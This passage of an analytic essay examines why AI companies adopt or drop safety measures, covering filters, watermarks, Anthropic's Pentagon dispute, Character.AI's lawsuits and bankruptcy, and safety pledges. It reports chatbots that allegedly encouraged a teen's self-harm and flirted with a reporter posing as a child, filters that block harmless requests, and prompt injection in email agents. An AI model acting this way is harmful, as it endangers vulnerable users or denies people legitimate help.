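| Longer testing or restricted release | The company and customers who have to wait | Users and third parties | Rarely, because the benefit is a failure that doesn't happen |
| Text watermark | Users who fear exposure or misjudgement; the company, if they leave | Teachers, clients and readers | Only as readers, and only if someone can check for them |

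Users can seldom see the benefit of these measures, so customer demand poorly explains why companies adopt some of them voluntarily. Filters are the clearest example because they mostly protect third parties and irritate paying customers. Anthropic still built them years before it watermarked text, partly to keep commitments in its safety framework, the published policy that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards.

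The size of the possible harm to the company explains more. A weapons attack planned with Claude's help could lead to lawsuits, new laws and perhaps the end of the business, whereas an essay not marked as AI-generated would do the company no comparable harm.

Engineering can also make a safety measure cheap enough to justify commercially. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on computing to run its models, and a catastrophe would cost it $50 billion. A filter that adds 23.7% to computing costs $2.37 billion a year, so it pays for itself only if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 4.7 percentage points. A filter that adds 1% costs $100 million a year and has to lower the chance by only 0.2 points. Better classifiers can also win back users whose harmless questions were blocked, such as biologists.

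Companies also seem to limit voluntary safety measures to what their market position allows. Moonshot removed enough of its model's hacking skill to keep it behind the best closed models, but kept it near the top in coding. Anthropic accepted broad filters on biology, which affected a minority of sessions, to avoid delaying the model for everyone. These examples come from companies that chose to publish what they did, so the examples probably make voluntary caution look more common than it is.

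Testing is the easiest of these measures to cut back. Each extra day of it delays all revenue from the product, and customers can't tell from using a model whether its developer tested it for six months or six days. Customers can notice a filter when it blocks their requests, but the public learned of o3's shorter testing only because people involved spoke to a newspaper.

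## Does caution lose customers or win them?

Customers rarely see how carefully a company tests a model, but they can follow a public dispute. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude on the department's terms, and the government responded by trying to cut the company off from federal business. Over the same months, many more Americans began paying for Claude. Anthropic was also advertising during the Super Bowl and selling popular new coding tools, which may also explain the growth, so the episode doesn't prove that caution wins customers.

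### The dispute with the Defense Department

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. Anthropic rejected its terms and publicly criticised the government's position. The government went further than a customer who simply buys elsewhere. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes how the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, ordered federal agencies to cut ties, and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with the company. A manufacturer that used Claude only for its accounts might have had to choose between Claude and its military work.

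The courts gave Anthropic a partial victory. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked the measures, finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude. Anthropic had also brought a separate, narrower case in Washington (Fortune, 2026, *Judge*). It lost that case in September, when the appeals court upheld the supply-chain label with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

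Consumer subscriptions to Claude, by contrast, grew. TechCrunch's *Anthropic's Claude popularity with paying consumers is skyrocketing* reported a surge in new subscribers in March 2026, based on card transactions. By late June, the number of consumers paying for Claude had grown 75% since January, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The figure comes from the data firm Indagari, which analysed the card spending of 28 million US consumers.

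Some of these people probably subscribed because of the dispute. Fortune (2026) describes a surge of consumer support after it, but says that an earlier surge of users came for Claude Code. Card data don't show why people subscribed. A reaction to one event should appear as a jump, but Indagari found that subscribers and revenue had risen steadily since January. A steady rise could hide a modest jump, but it suggests that other causes accounted for much of the growth.

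The growth in Anthropic's total revenue is even harder to attribute to the dispute. Annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion by early April. The extra $21 billion would require about 87 million new subscribers at $20 a month, so most of it must have come from businesses and heavier users. Outsiders have only the totals, but Anthropic could learn more by asking new subscribers why they came and checking a year later which of them had stayed.

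Even if the dispute did win many customers, it would be a poor guide to how customers respond to most safety measures. Subscribers who admired Anthropic's refusal got the same Claude as before because the restriction applied to somebody else, whereas a watermark or a biology filter restricts the paying customer. Some new subscribers may also have cared about surveillance, or disliked the government, without having a view on how carefully AI companies should test their models. The goodwill also did not prevent a backlash by April from users who thought Claude's performance had declined.

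### What business buyers pay for

Indagari's data cover consumers but not business contracts, whose terms are mostly private. Still, it is fairly clear that businesses have reason to pay for safety that prevents their own losses. If a model leaks a law firm's files or gives the firm's clients wrong advice, the firm loses money. The firm can also check for some of these failures before it signs, for example by running the model on a thousand old enquiries and counting the mistakes. Tsoy's travel agencies paid for safety training because they bore the cost of their chatbots' errors.

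A business has much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers. The law firm gains almost nothing if Claude is better at refusing to help make a nerve agent, and it has no practical way to measure the improvement. The firm may even see the safeguard as a fault, as programmers did when their harmless projects set off Fable 5's cybersecurity filter.

The Pentagon is an extreme example of such a buyer. Anthropic's restrictions made the product worse for the use it had in mind, and Judge Lin accepted that a customer may reject a supplier on those grounds. The dispute could also put off military contractors that agreed with Anthropic, because they want a supplier they can be sure of using next year.

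Executives who rank security first in surveys about choosing an AI supplier probably mean that their own company's data must be safe, so their answers do not show demand for weapons filters, let alone watermarks. Business demand can still pay for safeguards against failures that would harm both the buyer and outsiders. For example, a business whose AI agent reads incoming email needs a model that ignores malicious instructions hidden in the messages, and that protection also helps the people whose details are in its files.

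### Character.AI and the cost of too little caution

Character.AI, founded by former Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, lets people chat with AI versions of fictional or real characters. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. It became popular with children, and several families sued. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes two of the cases. One concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide minutes after messaging one of the company's chatbots. In the other, two Texas families allege that a chatbot encouraged self-harm and suggested that killing one's parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time.

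In October 2025, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited these chats to two hours a day, then lowered the limit over the following weeks. It also introduced age checks. It said it was acting partly because of questions from regulators, and that it was going further than its peers to protect minors.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the plaintiffs, called the ban a good first step. She asked how the company would verify ages and what would happen to young users who had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot and suddenly lost it. In Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, she argued that age limits should have been part of the original release, that the ban didn't change the incentives behind the design, and that adults are vulnerable too.

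On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, the US bankruptcy procedure that lets a business keep operating while it reorganises or finds a buyer. Two days later, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address safety and privacy. The coalition accused the company of marketing its product as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

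The company announced the result of its auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly to license some of the company's intellectual property. The two bids total about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation. The new owner will not receive the accounts of under-18s. The court was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December.

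### Why did Character.AI run out of money?

Character.AI's own explanations for its bankruptcy are broader than carelessness with children. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, interpreted the filings as showing that legal costs contributed but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

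The company's finances support Koebler's reading. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures that Koebler took from the chief executive's declaration to the court. The table shows the 2026 totals as monthly averages.

| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January–August 2026 | about $7 million |
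| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 | about $2.5 million |
| Revenue from all sources, at its peak | $5.3 million |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

Computing and salaries alone cost Character.AI about $9.5 million a month in 2026. Even in its best month for revenue, the company would have been about $4.2 million short before legal costs. It had been looking for a buyer or new funding in 2025, as PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* reported.

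Character.AI's ban on under-18s doesn't explain its losses either. The chief executive at the time said in an interview that fewer than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users gave their age as under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. Children often lie about their age, so the true share may have been higher. But even if it was 30%, and minors spent as much as adults, the ban would have cost the company $1.6 million a month at peak revenue, far less than it was losing.

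Demand for AI companion apps was growing. They earned $150 million from mobile users in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026).

The lawsuits could have harmed the company beyond the legal bills. OpenAI and Anthropic also have enormous computing costs, but as Koebler argues, they have repeatedly raised new money to cover them. Investors may have been unwilling to fund a company that might owe large damages to bereaved families. Or they may have decided from its revenue that it would never make a profit. The monthly figures don't show which explanation is right, or how many adults left because of the publicity.

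An age limit from the start would have cost Character.AI little revenue and might have spared children serious harm, but it would not have covered the company's computing costs. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that carelessness ruins a company. It is also weak evidence that Character.AI ruined itself by becoming careful, because it was losing money long before the ban.

### What people tell pollsters and what they buy

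In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. Sales of companion apps and Claude subscriptions both grew quickly, although an executive might expect a worried public to favour cautious companies or buy less AI. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users in February 2025, about the same that October, and more than 20 million a year later, according to the states' notice. These figures are rounded, and some may have been out of date when quoted, but they show no sign of a mass departure over the lawsuits. Claude's users objected loudly to its watermark, but Anthropic reported no rise in cancellations.

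Some of the difference comes from comparing different people. Those who pay for a chatbot are a minority, and may be less worried than those who don't. But the same person can also worry about AI and pay for it without contradiction. Suppose a woman pays $240 a year for a chatbot that is worth $300 to her, and would pay $100 a year to live in a country where AI developed more slowly. If she cancels, she loses $60 of value a year and AI develops just as fast. She is better off keeping the subscription and voting for a candidate who promises to slow down all AI companies.

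The poll is therefore better evidence of support for an industry-wide rule than of demand for a careful product. It covered the pace of the whole industry, which no customer can choose, and didn't cover what people would give up. A person may want slower development and still be annoyed when a filter blocks a question about their own lab results. Purchases are an equally poor guide to what people want from the industry, because no one can buy a product that slows it down. It is a mistake for a company to cite its sales as proof that the public approves of its safety record, or to expect a worried public to pay for caution.

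### Why hidden safety earns nothing

Some customers would pay more for a safer product if they could recognise one. Suppose parents would pay $5 a month more for a chatbot that was safe for their children, and that making it safe costs the company $2 a month per user. The work ought to be profitable. But if parents can't tell a safe chatbot from one whose maker only claims it is safe, both companies can charge the same price, and the honest one earns $2 less per user. Parents who learn that such claims mean little will stop paying extra for them, which leaves companies even less reason to do the work.

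Customers can also find it hard to tell whether a company is holding back a product out of caution. In April 2026, Anthropic was withholding a model called Mythos from the general public, citing security concerns. According to Fortune, some people questioned whether the real reason was that it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Either reason would produce the same delay, so customers who wanted to reward restraint had to trust Anthropic's explanation.

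Independent tests can make safety work profitable if safe products are much more likely to pass than unsafe ones. Suppose a safe chatbot passes a test 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time, and parents pay an extra $5 for any chatbot that passes. Making the product safe raises the company's expected income by 60% of $5, or $3 per user, which is more than the $2 it costs. If unsafe chatbots passed 60% of the time, the gain would be only $1.50, and the company would earn more by skipping the work.

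Fable 5's low science score, which counted refusals as failures, was accurate for a scientist deciding which model to buy, but it gave no credit for attacks the filter might prevent. A separate score for resistance to misuse would show buyers the filter's benefits as well as its drawbacks, provided that companies gave testers enough access. A business could then write a minimum score into its contracts.

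Outsiders can do some of the testing of companion chatbots without special access. In 2025, a reporter from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism told a Character.AI chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that she was a child, and it kept flirting with her. Character.AI later took down that chatbot and several others the Bureau had flagged. One conversation can't show how often this happens, but a tester posing as a child could hold a thousand with each company's chatbots and publish the share that went wrong. Parents would have good reason to read the results. A similar ranking for watermarks would mostly interest teachers and publishers, who can't reward the best company because other people, such as students, pay for the subscriptions.

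## Can companies keep safety promises that their rivals do not make?

A company can publicly promise safety measures that customers can't see and therefore can't reward. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft, and publish what the models could and couldn't do. The White House set no penalties and created no system for checking compliance.

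One of the eight commitments was to develop watermarks or provenance records, and tools for checking whether a company's own system had made a piece of content. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits this commitment to "audio or visual content", so OpenAI did not break it by withholding its text watermark. The commitment also covers only models more powerful than those available in July 2023, which included GPT-4 and DALL-E 2, and only systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermark. A company that was slow to develop one could therefore release unmarked pictures for a long time without clearly breaking the commitment.

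### Did the companies do what they promised?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. The researchers used only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

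The 16 companies scored an average of 53% on their commitments, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The watermarking commitment had the highest average, 92%, but that includes scores of 100% for the eight companies that made no audio or visual models and so had nothing to watermark. The other eight averaged 84%.

Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights. Eleven scored zero, and the average was about 17%. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower one.) A company with good security could still have scored zero, because it may have had good reasons to keep its defences secret, and most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything.

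All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. Only Google and Inflection published enough evidence that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. The study can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did, since a company might have done the same things without signing.

### Promises with exceptions for rivals

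A company's safety framework can be more specific than the White House commitments, but the company can change it. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. If another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its own safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably than the rival's.

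Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. One weakness is that a company can easily satisfy the condition about overall risk. Suppose a careless release by one developer raises the yearly chance of a major attack from 1% to 3%. Attackers can already use that model, so a second company that loosens its safeguards might add only 0.1 percentage points, which it could reasonably call a small increase. If ten companies do this one after another, they add a full percentage point, and each can say that it kept its promise.

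Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. An executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

Anthropic (2026) gave fuller reasons in its announcement. It had often been unable to tell whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped. And one company acting alone might be unable to build some of the safeguards that future models would need. A RAND report had described the highest level of protection against state hackers as "currently not possible".

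The last reason is the strongest, because a company that promises the impossible must eventually break its promise or stop work indefinitely. Uncertainty about dangerous abilities is a weaker reason, because a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous has a greater need for a rule about when to stop. Under the old policy, Anthropic added the safeguards anyway in such cases.

The old policy helped produce Anthropic's weapons classifiers, and the company still plans to maintain protections at least as strong, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic says it could introduce these safeguards alone at a reasonable cost, so the part of the policy that survived was one it already knew it could maintain without its rivals.

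Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argues that Anthropic's policies had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. She accuses the company of dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing.

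In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the dangers, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The nonprofit Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined them. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) notes that the signatories also included Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. People who want opposite things from the industry can therefore agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved.

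Anthropic announced and explained the February change the day it took effect, so "quietly" is an unfair description. But the change did weaken the pledge, and Anthropic can easily change the policy again. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a group of outside trustees. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May.

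### Would a pause by one company reduce the risk?

Anthropic's main defence is that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would carry on. The strength of this argument depends on how far ahead the company is. Suppose the leading company is four months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for a year. If the rival's pace doesn't change, the pause delays the most advanced AI by at most four months, and the rival then takes the lead. A pause by the company in third place wouldn't delay the most advanced AI, although it would prevent any harm from that company's own new models.

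A pause by the leading company could achieve more if its rivals copy its technology. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower development in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. Companies within one country also learn from each other, so a leader's pause may slow its domestic rivals somewhat.

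A company that drops its promise to pause can also make its rivals less careful. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

A pause can also be temporary. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the pause is serious. If negotiations fail and China is determined to race, he would resume development only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. A company could make a similar offer on a smaller scale by pausing for two months and resuming development only if its rivals refuse to join.

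The argument against pausing alone is therefore a good reason not to pause for much longer than a company's lead, but not a good reason to rule out pausing. Anthropic partly accepts this. In its February policy, it promises to delay a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The best models are now much closer in ability than they were in 2024, so the promise may seldom apply.

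Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*. But Anthropic kept its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons when the government tried to cut it off from federal business. A company can keep a costly promise that its rivals do not make, at least when the promise is narrow and the company has plenty of other customers.

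### Can a company's structure protect its promises?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider more than profit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, requires them to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Teachers who receive AI-written essays could plausibly count as materially affected. But the directors decide how much weight each interest gets, so the same duty could support either keeping or removing a watermark.

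Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to turn down a profitable offer. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than Twitter seemed to be worth that its directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered whether he was the right one.

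Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees vote through a special share that gives them no financial benefit. The trust elects three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent. If the trust's three directors wanted to delay a model and the other three wanted to release it, the seventh would decide.

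Gadinis adds that the trustees can't make everyday decisions and may be unable to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust. The founders' votes protect Anthropic from outside investors who want faster releases, but they don't protect its promises if the founders change their minds.

OpenAI's history shows how hard it can be for a board to use its formal powers. Its directors tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 because they didn't trust him to lead a safe company. A scholar quoted in Fortune (2026) says that Altman is still there and the directors who cared about safety have gone. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A nonprofit foundation appoints all its directors, and the foundation's safety committee can veto safety-related decisions.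 Vetoing a release may be easier than firing a popular chief executive, but the committee would still have to be willing to do it.

The risk factors in Anthropic's filing, which warn investors about what could go wrong, indicate the pressures its structure will have to withstand. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they fill about 94 pages. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that insurers might be unable to cover the damage. Its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. It also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases.

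Investors can therefore lose money whether Anthropic is careless or careful. The warnings don't commit the company to any safeguard, but they may make one easier to defend, because shareholders who complain about its cost will have been warned of the risk.

Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. If Anthropic believes this, it has the most reason to hurry the research that most needs caution. It has the money for cheaper safeguards, such as a watermark or a filter. By Mowshowitz's count it had $131 billion on hand, and its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive. But it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, which would make a long pause much harder to afford.

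### What can evaluators and staff reveal?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), they had started work by November. Anthropic says it can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

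An outside report is worth much less if a company can remove the worst findings. Anthropic's February policy addresses this problem for the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. In some circumstances, outside experts must review these reports. The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons. The public version can leave out more, such as trade secrets. Reviewers cannot reveal the missing passages, but they can say whether they agree with the reasons for removing them and whether the passages matter to any disagreement with Anthropic.

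Readers might learn that a reviewer considers a model more dangerous than Anthropic does, and that some of the evidence is in a passage they can't see. They couldn't judge who was right, but they would know what to ask about. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and none of its models yet required a review when it published the policy. Evaluators can expose a broken promise but can't make a company keep it, and a company that invited them voluntarily can stop inviting them.

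Staff can also expose problems. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He complained that the two companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026). Resigning publicly informs outsiders but also removes a worried person from the company. In its policy, Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and rules out contracts that would stop former employees from raising safety concerns.

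Competition for staff can encourage caution too. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account, but it is plausible because good AI researchers are scarce. Competition for staff would help most with measures that researchers care about, which may not include a watermark for teachers.

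In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They appealed to the government rather than asking their employers to slow down alone, so even worried staff may accept that some measures need rules that apply to every company.

### Promises that depend on rivals

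A conditional commitment binds a company only if its rivals accept the same constraint. Such a commitment can help when each company would choose to be careful if it expected the others to be. Anthropic's February policy makes a conditional commitment about its most capable models. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will match or exceed their safeguards and, if necessary, delay its own models.

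This promise is fragile because it depends on all competitors having good safeguards and being able to prove it. If five competitors matter and each has an independent 90% chance of doing both, the probability that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten competitors, it is about 35%.

Under OpenAI's clause, its safeguards apply unless a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones, whereas Anthropic's conditional promise applies only once its rivals have shown that they are careful. When nobody knows what the rivals are doing, OpenAI's safeguards still apply, but Anthropic's promise does not. A conditional promise therefore protects people better if it starts in force and the company has to justify an exception.

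Anthropic makes another promise that doesn't depend on what every competitor does. If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Better safeguards could spread this way even if some companies ignored them.

Companies also cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes technical reports on applying safety frameworks and helps members share information about risks. Its six members had the six highest scores in the study of the White House commitments, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

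The Forum probably deserves only part of the credit for its members' higher scores. Its members develop many of the leading models, so the commitments suited them better than a company that mainly uses other developers' models. Wang and colleagues also counted membership as evidence of sharing information about risks, which raised members' scores slightly. But signing early doesn't explain the difference well, since Inflection, which didn't belong to the Forum, signed at the same time as the six members and scored only 37%.

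Technical standards are easier to agree on because each company benefits when others use them. A signed record from one company's image generator is more useful if other companies' programs can read it. Of the eight companies in the study that made audio or visual models, six sat on the steering committee of the C2PA metadata standard.

Rivals also share watermarking technology. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, use Google's SynthID. Sharing a method can save a company engineering work without requiring it to slow down or give up customers. Readers may still need more than one detector, because each provider can keep its own key.

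### What does competition law allow?

US antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without a detailed inquiry. They weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. AI companies that agree on a file format or a common test for dangerous abilities can still compete on price, quality and speed. An agreement not to release better models until next year looks much more like a limit on output, because customers would have to wait for products that competition might have brought sooner.

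An agreement among AI companies to slow down could violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it would lead to unsafe construction. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies might have to defend their agreement with a similar argument.

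In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the potential harm to paid subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

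The consumers still have to prove there was an agreement. A company may decide on its own to slow down, even if it hopes that others will follow. A public promise to slow down if competitors do the same looks more like an offer, so a conditional commitment may carry a legal risk that a unilateral one doesn't.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", an attempt by the companies to shield themselves from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).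 *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and proposes structured safety talks instead.

A company can consistently want both a safety law and an antitrust exemption, since either could stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones. Suspicion of the exemption is still reasonable, because companies could use a broad one to delay a cheaper model, protect their profits and call the delay a safety measure. An exemption limited to particular dangerous abilities, with a regulator monitoring the companies' discussions, would be harder to abuse.

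Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law allows more coordination than the debate suggests. Even Amodei says only that "some forms" of coordination are legally challenging. Competition law is therefore a plausible reason for not agreeing on a slowdown, but a weak excuse for not sharing test methods or adopting a common watermark standard.

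### What happens when one large company stays out?

A company that refuses to join does the most damage when the people a measure is meant to restrain can simply use its product instead. The effect differs between norms:

| Norm | Effect of one large company staying out | Can the norm survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information about attacks | Members miss that company's reports | Yes, because members still learn from each other |
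| Signed metadata | Fewer files carry a record | Yes, because people who want to prove a file's origin can choose tools that support it |
| Text watermarks | People who want to hide their use of AI can switch | Partly |
| Weapons filters | Attackers can use the unprotected model | Partly, if that model is much less capable |
| A slowdown | The company can take the lead | Only briefly, unless its rivals are far ahead |

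Apple scored zero on the White House watermarking commitment and wasn't affiliated with C2PA at the time of the study, but the standard continued without it. One company's absence would weaken a text watermark more. If four chatbots have equal shares of use and three of them mark their text, about 75% of ordinary AI text carries a mark. But if two thirds of the students who cheat with the marked chatbots switch to the fourth, only 25% of cheating students' essays carry one. The watermarks could still help researchers estimate how much AI text is in circulation, but they would catch far fewer cheats.

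A company may also stay out of a shared safety commitment because it disagrees about what is safe. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral replied that the grading penalised open models, which let businesses build in the safety controls they need. It also objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. Mistral could perhaps still accept a shared test or file format, but it would have little reason to join a slowdown whose terms its larger competitors had written.

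## Which laws could stop careful companies from losing out?

A law can bind a company that would stay out of a voluntary norm, but a badly designed one can still leave careful companies at a disadvantage. Four tests help to judge a rule:

- Does it bind every serious competitor, meaning every company that customers might otherwise switch to?
- Can someone outside the company check whether it complies?
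- Is the expected penalty larger than what a company gains by evading the rule?
- Is the cost of the rule proportionate to the harm it prevents?

A smaller penalty can deter violations when compliance is easier to check. Suppose a company earns an extra $30 million a year by leaving out a safeguard. If a regulator has a 20% chance of catching it each year, the fine has to exceed $150 million. If better checks raise the chance to 90%, a fine of $34 million is enough.

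### Marking rules in California and China

California's AI Transparency Act does not require companies to mark text. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that the Act's duties apply only to images, video and audio, although a company that makes a text generator can count as a provider. The Act therefore does not reduce the choice of chatbots for a Californian student who wants unmarked text.

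The Act does better on pictures and sound. A 2025 amendment delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 (summarised in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*). The state then rewrote it with SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September. The original Act covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 removed that threshold, so the Act now covers nearly every generative AI system that the public can use in California.

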